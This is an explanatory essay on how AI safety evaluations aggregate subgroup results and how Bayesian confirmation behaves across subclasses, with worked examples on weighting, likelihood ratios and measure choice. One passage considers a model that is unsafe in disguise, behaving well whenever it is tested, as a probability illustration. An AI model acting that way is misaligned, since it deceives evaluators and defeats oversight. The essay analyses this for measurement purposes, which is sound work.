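# Reporting subgroup results in AI safety evaluations without misleading about the total

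## What a safety evaluation averages over

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI system behaves acceptably when a request or situation could lead to harm. Testers usually give the system many prompts, judge the answers and publish an average. Depending on the test, that average covers several systems, kinds of harm or groups of users, and it can be correct without fairly describing any of them.

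Suppose a consumer group puts 1,000 prompts to each of three chat assistants and announces that AI assistants give unsafe answers 10% of the time. The figure is correct, since 300 of the 3,000 answers were unsafe. But assistants A and B gave 10 unsafe answers each, and assistant C gave 280. Their rates are 1%, 1% and 28%, so none is close to 10%. Someone who relies on the 10% figure will overestimate the danger of A or B tenfold and think C is about a third as dangerous as it is.

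The 10% is the total, or aggregate, which is the single result for the whole test. A subgroup is any part of the test that gets its own result. A subclass is a subgroup made up of AI systems, such as large language models within all AI systems. The measure in this example is an unsafe-response rate, the share of answers that break the test's safety standard.

### Rates, scores, grades and judgements

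Most evaluations combine a set of prompts with a scorer, meaning a judge (often another language model) and the rules for calling an answer unsafe. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) took five benchmarks, which are fixed tests that anyone can rerun, and applied every scorer to every prompt set across 13 open-source models. They generated each answer once and reused it, so every scorer rated the same answers. On the prompts of one benchmark, ForbiddenQuestions, its own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe, while the other four scorers rated about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% unsafe. An unsafe-response rate therefore depends on the prompt set and the scorer as well as the system.

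Rates are the most common kind of result. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 rely mainly or wholly on the share of answers that pass or fail. Others use a score, such as 1 to 5 for how harmful an answer is, or a letter grade from A to F. Averaging such scores assumes that the steps between them are equal in size, but few benchmarks justify their steps. Only 36 of the 210 distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels they chose. An average can also fall where there are few individual scores. On HEx-PHI, which has a five-point scale, Khan and Hadfield-Menell found a mean of about 2.5, with the scores clustered at the two ends.

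Some safety results are risk judgements rather than rates. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, places Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. By OpenAI's definition, Astra can therefore, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. The label describes what the model can do and has no denominator, so a reader cannot convert it into how often the model does it.

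### Three ways to split a result

Testers can split results by AI system, by prompt or harm, and by user or condition. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) splits results in the first two ways, in a table covering three new models (Sol, Terra and Luna) and eight categories of forbidden content. OpenAI publishes no total for the table, but an equal-weight average of the eight categories gives unsafe-response rates of 7.0% for Sol, 7.2% for Terra and 7.9% for Luna. These averages make the models look similar and moderately safe, but the rates for gore (graphic or gratuitously gory content) are much higher, at 29.2%, 40.0% and 41.5%. No other category exceeds 6.6% for any of the three models.

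Results can be split by who is using the system and what protections are in place. For Astra, OpenAI reports separate results for users under 18 with age-specific protections, and it tests some conversations about self-harm and violence with an added safeguard that combines warning signs across conversations. A system's output can also be about people who don't use it. *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI* (Burnell, 2023) gives the example of a program that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy overall, but was wrong for 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

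Every answer falls under all three splits, since it comes from some system, responds to some prompt and occurs under some condition. Results that look uniform along one split may be very uneven along another, as in the GPT-5.6 table. For this reason, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026), in *EVALUATION CARDS*, object to publishing a result as only a model, a benchmark name and a score. They argue that almost every benchmark has internal divisions, and that a claim is often defensible only at the level of those divisions.

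### The total as a weighted average

Write $r_g$ for the unsafe-response rate in subgroup $g$, and $w_g$ for that subgroup's share of all the answers. The total rate $R$ is

$$R = \sum_g w_g r_g, \qquad \sum_g w_g = 1.$$

If subgroup $g$ contributes $n_g$ of the $N$ answers, and a fraction $r_g$ of those $n_g$ answers is unsafe, it contributes $n_g r_g$ unsafe answers. Adding these counts across subgroups and dividing by $N$ gives the overall unsafe rate. This is an average of the subgroup rates with weights $n_g/N$, which together make up the mix.

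Suppose an assistant answers unsafely on 2% of fraud prompts and 12% of self-harm prompts. With 900 fraud prompts and 100 self-harm prompts, its total is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. With 500 of each, the same assistant's total is 7%, and with 100 fraud prompts and 900 self-harm prompts it is 11%. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the share of self-harm prompts adds one point to the total, which can take any value from 2% to 12%. The subgroup rates also can't be recovered from the total, since an assistant that fails on 7% of both kinds of prompt would also get 7% on the even mix. If two assistants face different mixes, one can do better in every subgroup and still have a worse total.

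Even with identical prompts, evaluators must choose whether to weight items equally (micro averaging) or subgroups equally (macro averaging). *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for applied researchers, gives an example in which a classifier gets 80 of 100 cases right across three classes. Pooling the cases gives a recall (the share of true cases found) of 80.0%. Averaging the three classes' recalls gives 74.4%, because the classifier finds only half of the cases in one class, and that class counts for a third of the average.

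*RePolicy* (2026), a paper on tools that detect unsafe behaviour by AI agents, weights six benchmarks equally in its overall score, although they range from 289 to 2,653 examples. An example in the smallest benchmark therefore counts about nine times as much as one in the largest. Equal weighting is reasonable, since the largest benchmark would otherwise dominate just because it has more examples, but another option is to pool all the examples and count each one equally.

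The choice of weights sometimes hardly matters. In genomics, *GENEB* (2026) ranked 40 models on 100 tasks in 13 categories, first with equal weight per category and then with equal weight per task. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.988. Such agreement is likely when models that do well in one category also do well in the others.

The GPT-5.6 models do not follow that pattern. Terra has a lower unsafe-response rate than Sol in seven of the eight categories, but Sol has the lower equal-weight total because it does much better on gore. Equal weighting makes gore 12.5% of the total. If that share were below about 11%, with the other seven categories sharing the rest equally, Terra would have the lower total. The ranking therefore depends on how much gore counts. Several of the gaps between the models are small enough that chance could explain them, so these results are poor evidence about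 which model is safer.

### Where the weights come from

The people who build a safety test usually determine its weights. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a set of 5,717 prompts in Kazakh, has between 506 and 562 prompts in each of 11 categories. This balance is useful for comparing categories, but it also makes each harm about 9% of a pooled total, however often Kazakh speakers ask about it. *ICAT* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict physical accidents, has 291 cases about heat and fire and only 27 about lasers and radiation. The paper states that these shares reflect the source material and construction choices, not how often such incidents happen in the real world.

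Yu and colleagues estimated how often several models would leave different types of request unrefused in real use. For each type, they multiplied the share that a model did not refuse on the AIR 2024 benchmark by how common such requests are in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, refused similar shares of the requests for sexual content (80.6%) and those about violence and extremism (84.8%), but sexual content made up 5.93% of WildChat queries and violence and extremism 0.79%. Unrefused requests for sexual content were therefore estimated at about 1.15% of all queries, nearly ten times the 0.12% for violence and extremism.

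Their figures also show how the mix of categories changes the total. Across the four categories they use (self-harm and hate are the other two), Haiku failed to refuse 10.4% of requests if each category counts equally, and 18.5% if each counts in proportion to its WildChat share. Yu and colleagues caution that WildChat is not a representative sample of users, so the 18.5% illustrates the method and should not be read as Haiku's failure rate in actual use.

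Even after the categories are reweighted, the prompts within a category may be unusually hard. OpenAI built the GPT-5.6 table from real conversations in which its existing models had not yet given ideal answers, and warns that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". Sol's answers were unsafe on 5.2% of the sexual-content prompts. In a simulation based on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of turns would break the sexual-content policy. Dividing one rate by the other would be a mistake, because the 5.2% is a share of difficult prompts about sex and the 0.07% is a share of all turns on any subject. The gap between them reflects both the difficulty of the prompts and the rarity of the topic.

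Hard prompts can also mislead about the direction of change. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took a representative sample of past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model rewrite the last answer in each, and used the results to forecast behaviour after release. They compared these forecasts with ones based on prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the frequency of a type of forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and the hard prompts in 7, which is close to chance. The simulation still greatly underestimated one kind of misbehaviour, which turned out to be 21 times as common as forecast. Hard prompts remain better for finding out how a model fails in rare and dangerous situations, which a random sample of ordinary traffic may barely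 contain.

### From a rate to a degree of belief

Evaluators compute a rate by counting answers, but readers of an evaluation often want to know how confident to be in a claim about the system, such as the claim that it has a hidden flaw. In probability theory, a claim's prior is its probability before considering the evidence, and its posterior is its probability afterwards. Evidence supports a claim if the posterior is higher than the prior, and counts against it if the posterior is lower.

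Suppose that one in six systems of a certain type has the flaw, so that the prior is 1/6. A test raises an alarm for 60% of the flawed systems and 20% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is how probable the evidence is if the claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. For an alarm it is 60/20, or 3. To use it, turn the prior into odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false: 1/6 divided by 5/6 is 1/5. Bayes' rule then gives

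$$\text{posterior odds} = \text{prior odds} \times \text{likelihood ratio} = \tfrac{1}{5} \times 3 = \tfrac{3}{5}.$$

Odds of 3 to 5 give a posterior of 3/8, or 37.5%. Counting gives the same answer. Among 60 such systems, 10 have the flaw, and 6 of those set off the alarm. Of the 50 sound systems, 10 also set it off. So 6 of the 16 alarms, or 3/8, are for flawed systems.

The alarm supports the claim that the system is flawed, but the system is still more likely to be sound. The ratio of 3 tripled the odds of a flaw, from 1:5 to 3:5. Tripling the probability would have brought it to 1/2. With a prior of 1/2, the same alarm would have raised the probability to 3/4. The absence of an alarm is also evidence. Flawed systems produce no alarm 40% of the time and sound ones 80%, a ratio of 1/2, which lowers the prior of 1/6 to 1/11.

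The likelihood ratio is one of several measures of how strong evidence is. The 60% and 20% used to calculate it are totals, each an average over some mix of systems.

### Frequency, belief and the reader

The consumer group's 10% is the rate of unsafe answers for these three assistants and these prompts, equally weighted. A broader claim needs a reference population, the set of systems, prompts or people that the rate is supposed to describe. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates a model's accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from its accuracy on the larger population of similar questions. The uncertainty is greater for the larger population, and two models can differ significantly on the fixed questions without differing significantly on the population.

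How much the evidence should change anyone's belief depends on the claim. C's 280 unsafe answers are overwhelming evidence that C is less safe than A on prompts like these. They are no reason to think worse of A, because we can judge A from its own thousand answers.

Readers may take the headline to mean that every assistant fails one time in ten, that a typical one does, or that the next answer on their own screen has a one-in-ten chance of being unsafe. The test data cannot show which of these they will believe. Wording may help. Yu and colleagues advise evaluators to write "observed frequency" instead of "probability", because "probability" encourages readers to generalise beyond the test. A benchmark's name can also mislead. Reuel and colleagues trace the statement that GPT-5 scores 0.994 on MATH to a single organisation's report of its score on the advanced-mathematics part of a benchmark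 called MATH-500.

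## When evidence supports a subclass and counts against the whole class

A single test result can raise the probability that a system is a safe language model and lower the probability that it is a safe AI system, even though every safe language model is a safe AI system. This can happen when the test is sound and the arithmetic is correct.

The mistaken inference rests on the special consequence condition, which Hempel (1945) proposed in *Studies in the Logic of Confirmation (II.)* as one requirement for any account of how evidence supports a claim. As Salmon words it in *Confirmation and Relevance*, if an observation report confirms a hypothesis, "then it also confirms every consequence" of that hypothesis. "Confirms" here means "supports", and a consequence is any claim that must be true if the hypothesis is. In 1950, Rudolf Carnap showed in *Logical Foundations of Probability* that the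 condition fails when support means an increase in probability.

### Carnap's chess tournament

Carnap's counterexample needs only counting. Ten people enter a chess tournament, and each has the same chance of winning.

| | Local players | Out-of-towners |
|---|---|---|
| Juniors | 1 man, 2 women | 2 men |
| Seniors | 2 men | 3 women |

Five of the ten players come from out of town, so the probability that an out-of-towner wins is 0.5. If we learn that a woman won, that probability rises to 0.6, because three of the five women come from out of town. "An out-of-towner won" entails "an out-of-towner or a senior won", but learning that a woman won lowers the probability of this broader claim from 0.7 to 0.6. Seven of the ten players are out-of-towners or seniors, and four of those seven are men, whom the evidence rules out. That leaves three of the five women.

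### An unknown system

The same thing can happen with AI systems. Suppose an investigator does not know what kind of system they have. From past experience, the probability is 0.2 that it is a safe language model, 0.4 that it is a safe system of another kind, and 0.4 that it is unsafe. When asked for something harmful, the system declines and gives a well-written explanation. Safe language models do this 90% of the time, safe systems of other kinds 10% of the time (few of them write prose), and unsafe systems 50% of the time.

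| What the system is | Prior | Probability of the evidence | Prior × probability | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe language model | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.429 |
| Safe system of another kind | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.095 |
| Unsafe system | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.476 |

The products in the fourth column add up to 0.42, and dividing each by 0.42 gives the posteriors. The probability of "safe language model" rises from 0.20 to 0.43. The probability of "safe", which covers the first two rows, falls from 0.60 to 0.52.

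"Safe" is a composite claim because it covers both language models and other systems, and a polite refusal is much more likely from a safe language model than from other safe systems. Averaged over all safe systems, the probability of the polite refusal is 0.22/0.60, or about 0.37, compared with 0.5 for unsafe systems. The likelihood ratio for "safe" is therefore about 0.73, so the refusal counts against that claim. The refusal supports "safe language model" with a likelihood ratio of 3, because its probability is 0.9 if that claim is true and 0.3 if it is false. The 0.37 would be higher if language models made up a larger share of the safe systems.

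Suppose half of the unsafe systems are language models, and that language models refuse in this way 90% of the time and other systems 10%, whether or not they are safe. That gives the 50% refusal rate for unsafe systems. The refusal is then no evidence about safety within either kind of system. It only raises the probability that the system is a language model, from 0.40 to 0.86. In this population half of the language models are safe, compared with two thirds of the other systems, so the refusal slightly lowers the probability that the system is safe. Yet it greatly raises the probability that the system is a safe language model, because most of the doubt about that claim was about whether the system was a language model at all.

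### Claims about every system

The claims so far have been about one system. The entailment reverses for claims about all systems, so "all AI systems are safe" entails "all language models are safe". The claim about the whole class is now the stronger one, and a single failure in any AI system refutes it.

Suppose a tester gives a probability of 0.5 to "all language models are safe" and, independently, 0.5 to "all other AI systems are safe". The probability that all AI systems are safe is then 0.25. The tester examines some language models and finds no failures, a result that is certain if all language models are safe and has a probability of 0.5 if they are not. The probability that all language models are safe rises to 2/3. Then a delivery robot injures someone, which reduces the probability that all AI systems are safe to zero but leaves the probability for language models at 2/3. Together,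 the results support the subclass claim and refute the class claim. This is consistent with Hempel's condition, which only concerns what follows from a claim that the evidence supports.

The condition does fail one step earlier. Before the robot's accident, the clean results for language models had raised the probability that "all AI systems are safe" from 0.25 to 0.33, although nobody had tested any other kind of system. That claim entails "all other AI systems are safe", whose probability stayed at 0.5. The broader claim became more probable only because the tests supported the part of it about language models. A company could truthfully announce that tests of its chatbots had made it more probable that all its products are safe, and the announcement would contain no information about its robots.

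Philosophers call this the problem of irrelevant conjunction. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation and Induction* illustrates it with Mercury's orbit, which is evidence for general relativity. On an older theory, evidence supports any hypothesis that predicts it, so the orbit also supports the combined claim that general relativity is true and there is life on Mars. According to the chapter *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses*, the combined claim gains support on the probabilistic account too. But that account drops the special consequence condition, so it doesn't follow that Mercury's orbit supports life on Mars. It is good that the condition fails, because otherwise evidence for one claim could be used to support any other.

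Evidence can support a general claim while counting against a particular case of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) gives the example of learning that one company's revenue grew. This supports the claim that every company in its sector grew, since the whole sector may have expanded. But it can lower the probability that a particular competitor grew, since the first company may have taken that competitor's customers.

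Evidence can also support a claim about each part of a class while counting against the claim about the whole. Suppose a company makes chatbots and robots, and each product line independently has a 0.2 probability of being safe throughout. A trustworthy auditor then reveals that exactly one line is safe throughout. The probability for each line rises from 0.2 to 0.5, but the probability that both are safe falls from 0.04 to zero. Salmon gets the same figures in an example from physics. Two atoms each emit a particle, which has a 0.2 probability of being an electron. The two particles then destroy each other, which happens only if one is an electron and the other is a positron, its positively charged counterpart.

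Evidence that rules out two claims both being true can raise the probability of each only if their priors add up to less than 1, because their posteriors can add up to at most 1. Someone who was 60% confident in each product line could not become more confident in both after hearing the auditor's remark.

Sentences in safety reports usually describe a class in general or on average, and rarely a single unidentified system. "The results support the safety of language models but not of AI systems" would normally mean that language models as a class meet some standard and AI systems as a class do not. If the standard is that every system must be safe, the sentence is unsurprising, because one unsafe robot would make the claim about AI systems false without affecting the claim about language models. If the standard is an average rate, neither claim entails the other, because the total depends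 on the mix of systems. The surprising pattern in the table, where the narrower claim entails the broader one but only the narrower one gains support, requires a claim about a particular system whose kind is in doubt, such as one an investigator knows only from a transcript. Writers can prevent most of the confusion by saying "every system", "systems on average" or "this system".

### Subclasses that do not overlap

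A class claim cannot fall if every part of it rises, provided the parts are mutually exclusive and leave nothing out. Let $H_1, \dots, H_n$ be claims of which at most one can be true, and let $H$ be the claim that one of them is true. The probability of $H$ is then the sum of their probabilities, both before and after the evidence $E$. If $P(H_i \mid E) > P(H_i)$ for every $i$, then

$$P(H \mid E) = \sum_i P(H_i \mid E) > \sum_i P(H_i) = P(H).$$

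Salmon gives this proof for two claims, but it works for any number. The following medical example is adapted from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If antibiotics fail to cure an infection, the failure may support each of several viral diagnoses. If those diagnoses exclude each other and cover every viral cause, the failure must also support the claim that the cause is a virus.

In the example of the unknown system, "safe language model" gained 0.229 in probability and "safe system of another kind" lost 0.305, so "safe" fell by 0.076. Whenever a subclass claim rises and the class claim falls, the rest of the class must have lost more than the subclass gained. A reader who sees such a result should therefore ask which other systems became less likely, and why. In the example, safe systems of other kinds became less likely because they seldom write prose, which has little to do with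 safety.

The proof is also a check on other people's reasoning. Suppose an analyst says that the evidence supports "safe language model", "safe image generator" and "safe robot", but counts against "safe". Then either the arithmetic is wrong, the list omits some kind of safe system, or some systems belong to more than one item on it. The check applies to probabilities of exclusive claims about the same thing, but not to rates within groups, which can all go up while the overall rate goes down.

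### Subclasses that overlap

Many categories of AI system do overlap, since a robot may run on a language model that also generates images. For overlapping claims the proof fails, because adding their probabilities counts the overlap twice. The correct sum for two claims $A$ and $B$ is

$$P(A \text{ or } B) = P(A) + P(B) - P(A \text{ and } B).$$

In a medical example from Salmon, a doctor is 98% sure after a quick examination that a patient called Jones has pneumonia, but has no idea whether it is bacterial or viral. Each type has a probability of 0.50, and there is a 0.02 chance that Jones has both. The doctor then orders a test that is good at detecting the rare patients with both types. Anyone else who tests positive usually has neither. Jones tests positive, which raises the probability of each type to 0.90 and the probability of both to 0.89. The probability that Jones has pneumonia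 at all falls from 0.98 to 0.90 + 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.91.

Before the test, nearly all the probability of pneumonia was in cases with exactly one type. The positive result almost eliminates those cases and moves most of their probability to "both" and some to "neither". The same could happen with a safety test for two flaws in a model, if the test mainly flags models that have both flaws, sometimes flags models that have neither, and rarely flags models with exactly one. A positive result can then raise the probability of each flaw while lowering the probability that the model has at least one of them.

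Koscholke (2024), in *A New Condition for Agglomeration in Bayesian Confirmation*, proved that the chance of "both" has to rise in cases like this. Support does not generally agglomerate, which means that evidence can support two claims separately without supporting the claim that both are true. The auditor's remark about the two product lines is an example. But support does agglomerate if the evidence also supports "neither claim is true", which amounts to evidence against "at least one of the claims is true". Koscholke calls this condition NOR-confirmation.

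To see why, write $\Delta$ for the change that the evidence makes to a probability. The formula for overlapping claims holds before and after the evidence, so it also holds for the changes:

$$\Delta(A \text{ or } B) = \Delta(A) + \Delta(B) - \Delta(A \text{ and } B).$$

If the left side is negative while $\Delta(A)$ and $\Delta(B)$ are positive, then $\Delta(A \text{ and } B)$ must be larger than their sum. For Jones, the probability of "both" rose by 0.87, while the probability of each type rose by 0.40. In the chess tournament, the probability that the winner is both a senior and an out-of-towner rises from 0.3 to 0.6 when we learn that a woman won, while the probabilities of "senior" and "out-of-towner" rise by only 0.1 each.

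Koscholke finds it puzzling that evidence for "neither" should guarantee evidence for "both", and asks other theorists to explain why. Algebra explains most of it. If two claims each become more probable while the probability that at least one is true falls, the probability that both are true must rise.

Koscholke generated 10 million probability distributions at random. In about 2.5% of them, the evidence supported each of two claims and also supported "neither is true". That was about 10% of the distributions in which the evidence supported both claims. Testers choose their tests and hypotheses for a purpose, not at random, so the frequency in practice could be much higher or lower. Salmon called such possibilities shocking but admitted to having no real case from the history of science. However, if two claims are independent of each other both when the evidence is present and when it is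 absent, evidence that supports each of them must also support "at least one is true".

### When support carries over

Evidence for a subclass claim often supports the class claim, and several conditions guarantee that it does. Tomoji Shogenji published one in 2003 for a more general problem. If evidence $E$ supports a claim $A$, and $A$ supports a claim $B$, $E$ does not always support $B$. Roche shows this with a pack of cards in *A weaker condition for transitivity in probabilistic support*. "The card is a heart" supports "the card is red", and "the card is red" supports "the card is a diamond", but a heart is never a diamond.

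Shogenji's condition is that $A$ screens off $E$ from $B$. This means that once we know whether $A$ is true, $E$ makes no further difference to the probability of $B$:

$$P(B \mid E, A) = P(B \mid A) \quad\text{and}\quad P(B \mid E, \text{not-}A) = P(B \mid \text{not-}A).$$

Under this condition $P(B)$ and $P(B \mid E)$ are both weighted averages of the same two numbers, $P(B \mid A)$ and $P(B \mid \text{not-}A)$. Only the weight on $A$ differs. Subtracting one average from the other gives

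$$P(B \mid E) - P(B) = \frac{[P(B \mid A) - P(B)] \times [P(A \mid E) - P(A)]}{1 - P(A)}.$$

If $A$ supports $B$ and $E$ supports $A$, both brackets are positive, so $E$ supports $B$.

The formula also accounts for the polite refusal in the version where language models refuse at the same rate whether or not they are safe. Let $A$ be "this is a language model" and $B$ be "this is safe". The refusal raises the probability of $A$ by 0.457, but $A$ lowers the probability of $B$ by 0.10. The product, divided by 0.60, is −0.076, which is the fall in the probability of $B$ from 0.60 to 0.52. If both factors are negative, their product is positive, so evidence against $A$ supports $B$ when $A$ is evidence against $B$. This is why, as *Transitivity and partial screening off* points out, screening off lets support, but not counter-evidence, pass along a chain.

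Roche showed that Shogenji's condition is stronger than necessary. Its two equals signs can be replaced with "greater than or equal to" signs, since it does no harm if $E$ raises the probability of $B$ further. Suppose Sally, a reliable witness, reports that a neighbour's new car is a Ferrari. If Sally is wrong about the make, the car is still more likely than most to be a sports car. Shogenji's condition therefore fails, but Roche's holds, and the report supports "the neighbour has a new sports car".

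When $A$ is a subclass of $B$, only the second half of the condition needs checking, because $A$ entails $B$ and the probability of $B$ given $A$ is therefore 1 with or without the evidence. In the example, this means setting aside the safe language models and asking whether the refusal lowers the chance that one of the remaining systems is safe. That chance is 0.40/0.80, or 0.5, without the refusal and 0.04/0.24, or about 0.17, with it, so the condition fails. It would hold if safe systems of other kinds refused politely at least as often as unsafe systems, which do so half the time.

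The condition is sufficient but not necessary. "Safe" would become more probable if safe systems of other kinds refused politely more than 30% of the time. In *Confirmation, Transitivity, and Moore*, Roche and Shogenji discuss two further sufficient conditions for cases of entailment. The "addition" condition requires that the rest of the class not become less probable, but here "safe system of another kind" fell from 0.40 to 0.10. The "dragging" condition requires the posterior of the subclass claim to exceed the prior of the class claim. If "safe language model" had ended at 0.70, "safe" would have risen from 0.60 to at least 0.70. But "safe language model" ended at 0.43, so "safe" could fall.

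In a well-known case where all these conditions fail, a zoo visitor sees an animal that looks like a zebra. Its appearance supports "it is a zebra", which entails "it is not a mule cleverly disguised as a zebra". But a disguised mule would look just like a zebra, so the animal's appearance also raises the probability that it is a disguised mule.

In safety testing, the counterpart of the mule is a model that is unsafe but behaves well whenever someone tests it. Suppose a model has a probability of 0.7 of being safe, 0.2 of being openly unsafe and 0.1 of being unsafe in disguise. Safe and disguised models always pass the test, and openly unsafe ones always fail. A pass raises the probability of "safe" from 0.7 to 0.875. It also raises the probability of "unsafe in disguise" from 0.1 to 0.125, so the probability of "not unsafe in disguise" falls from 0.9 to 0.875, even though "safe" entails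 it. The developer has good reason to be more confident in the model, but not because the test helped to rule out a disguise.

### Support as high probability

Hempel's condition always holds if "supports" means "makes highly probable". An entailed claim is true whenever the claim that entails it is true, so it is at least as probable. If the probability of "safe language model" given the evidence exceeds 0.8, or any other threshold, so does the probability of "safe".

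Carnap called the two meanings "firmness" and "increase of firmness", and suspected that Hempel had drifted from one to the other. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this uncharitable. Hempel also required that evidence support whatever it entails, and high probability meets that requirement as well, so Hempel need not have mixed up the two ideas. *The Confirmation of Scientific Hypotheses* replies, in effect, that Hempel cannot have meant high probability, because he held that one black raven supports "all ravens are black", and one raven does not make that claim probable. The reply seems right about ravens, and Salmon reports that in 1964 Hempel broadly accepted Carnap's approach.

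It is easy to confuse a rise in probability with a high probability. Karl Popper thought an example with a die exposed a contradiction in Carnap's theory. Learning that a throw came out even raises the probability of a six from 1/6 to 1/3 and lowers the probability of "not a six" from 5/6 to 2/3, yet "not a six" is still more probable. Salmon explains that this is a contradiction only if the same word has to describe both how the probability changed and how high it is now. Carnap later conceded that the first edition of *Logical Foundations of Probability* had also failed to distinguish the two.

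There is a case for keeping Hempel's condition with the high-probability meaning. People who decide whether to release a system need to know how probable it is that the system is safe, and to draw conclusions from the claims they accept. If the developer in the last example accepts claims with a probability above 0.8, it can accept "safe" at 0.875 and then accept "not unsafe in disguise", which has the same probability. A rule that allowed the first and forbade the second would be hard to use.

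If evidence "supports" a hypothesis whenever the resulting probability is above a threshold, the word no longer describes what the test contributed. Suppose a system has a 0.95 probability of being safe before a test that safe systems pass 90% of the time and unsafe ones 60%. After a pass the probability is 0.97, and after a failure it is 0.83. With a threshold of 0.8, both results "support" safety, so the developer could claim support whatever the outcome. The statistician I. J. Good, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, objected to saying that evidence confirmed a hypothesis if it had made the hypothesis less probable, however probable it remained.

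Roche and Shogenji show that the original problem returns if evidence must both raise a claim's probability and leave it high to count as support. In the example of the disguised model, "safe" meets both requirements, while the probability of "not unsafe in disguise" is high enough but has fallen. If "support" guarantees that a test has raised a claim's probability, then a test can support a claim without supporting everything the claim entails. Reporting the direction and level together, as in "the probability that the system is safe fell from 0.60 to 0.52", avoids having to choose a meaning of "support".

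## Why ratio measures of evidence depend on priors and on the population

Even someone who knows where a claim's probability started and where it ended may disagree with others about how strong the evidence was. Philosophers have proposed many measures of strength. For a claim $H$ and evidence $E$, three of the most common are the difference $D$, the probability ratio $R$ and the likelihood ratio $L$:

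$$D = P(H \mid E) - P(H), \qquad R = \frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(H)}, \qquad L = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not-}H)}.$$

*Unfolding the grammar of Bayesian confirmation* (Festa and Cevolani, 2017) attributes the difference, $D$, to Carnap and the probability ratio, $R$, to the economist John Maynard Keynes, who introduced it in 1921. All three measures match on whether evidence supports a claim, because $D$ is above 0 exactly when $R$ and $L$ are above 1, but they often differ on how strongly the evidence supports it.

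### The ceiling on the probability ratio

Suppose that 10% of the robots and 80% of the chatbots on sale meet a safety standard. For both kinds of system, an audit passes 80% of those that meet the standard and 20% of those that do not, so a pass has a likelihood ratio of 4. Of 1,000 robots, the audit passes 80 that meet the standard and 180 that do not, so the probability that a robot with a pass meets the standard is 80/260, or 0.31. Of 1,000 chatbots, it passes 640 that meet the standard and 40 that do not, so the probability is 640/680, or 0.94.

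A pass therefore triples the probability for a robot and raises it by only 18% for a chatbot. A reader could easily conclude that the audit works better on robots. In fact it separates good systems from bad ones equally well in both groups, and the chatbots just had less room to rise. No evidence can multiply a prior of 0.8 by more than 1.25, because that already makes the claim certain. In general $R$ cannot exceed $1/P(H)$, and its relation to the likelihood ratio is

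$$R = \frac{L}{1 + (L-1)\,P(H)}.$$

When the prior is close to zero, $R$ is almost equal to $L$. As the prior approaches 1, $R$ approaches 1 however large $L$ is. The table shows how a likelihood ratio of 4 changes four different priors. Its last column gives another measure from the literature, the rise in probability as a share of the largest possible rise.

| Prior | Posterior | Difference | Probability ratio | Share of doubt removed |
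|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 3.1 | 23% |
| 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 2.0 | 50% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.14 | 1.2 | 71% |

Only the likelihood ratio is the same in every row. As the prior rises, the probability ratio falls and the share of doubt removed grows. The difference is largest at a prior of one third and shrinks as the prior approaches 0 or 1.

The percentage change also depends on whether we report the probability that a system meets the standard or the probability that it falls short. After a pass, the probability of falling short drops from 0.20 to 0.06 for a chatbot, a relative fall of 71%, and from 0.90 to 0.69 for a robot, a relative fall of 23%. A company that wanted its audit to look useful for chatbots could report the 71% fall in the probability of falling short, and a critic could describe the same result as an 18% rise in the probability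 of meeting the standard.

### Conclusions that depend on the measure

Which of two claims a piece of evidence supports more can also depend on the measure. Suppose an unsafe answer came from assistant X (probability 0.1), Y (0.8) or Z (0.1). The answer carries a disclaimer, which X adds to 90% of its unsafe answers, Y to 80% and Z to 10%. The disclaimer raises the probability that the answer came from X from 0.100 to 0.122, and from Y from 0.800 to 0.865. It supports X more by the probability ratio (1.22 against 1.08), but Y more by the difference (0.065 against 0.022) and the likelihood ratio (1.60 against 1.25).

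In *The Plurality of Bayesian Measures of Confirmation* (1999), Fitelson showed that many arguments in Bayesian confirmation theory depend on the choice of confirmation measure, usually without their proponents noticing. An argument that is valid with one measure may fail with another, so it has an unstated premise about which measure is right. Fitelson called this the problem of measure sensitivity.

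One of the arguments concerns irrelevant conjunction. In the earlier example, clean tests of language models raised the probability that all language models are safe from 0.5 to 0.67, and the probability that all AI systems are safe from 0.25 to 0.33. A natural reply to the worry about untested systems is that the tests support the broader claim, but less strongly. Its support is smaller when measured by the difference in probabilities (0.08 against 0.17) or by the likelihood ratio (1.5 against 2), but the probability ratio is 1.33 for both claims.

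Measure sensitivity would matter less if the measures shared a substantial principle. Festa and Cevolani looked for one among the principles that link support to likelihoods. They considered measures that depend only on the prior and posterior and increase with the posterior, a class that includes $D$, $R$ and $L$. The one principle they found that holds for all of these measures is, in their words, "nearly trivial". Under this principle, evidence supports two claims equally if it is equally probable under both claims and equally probable under their negations. Two such claims either have the same prior and the same posterior or are both unaffected by the evidence, so it would be odd for any measure to assign them different degrees of support.

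### The Matthew effect

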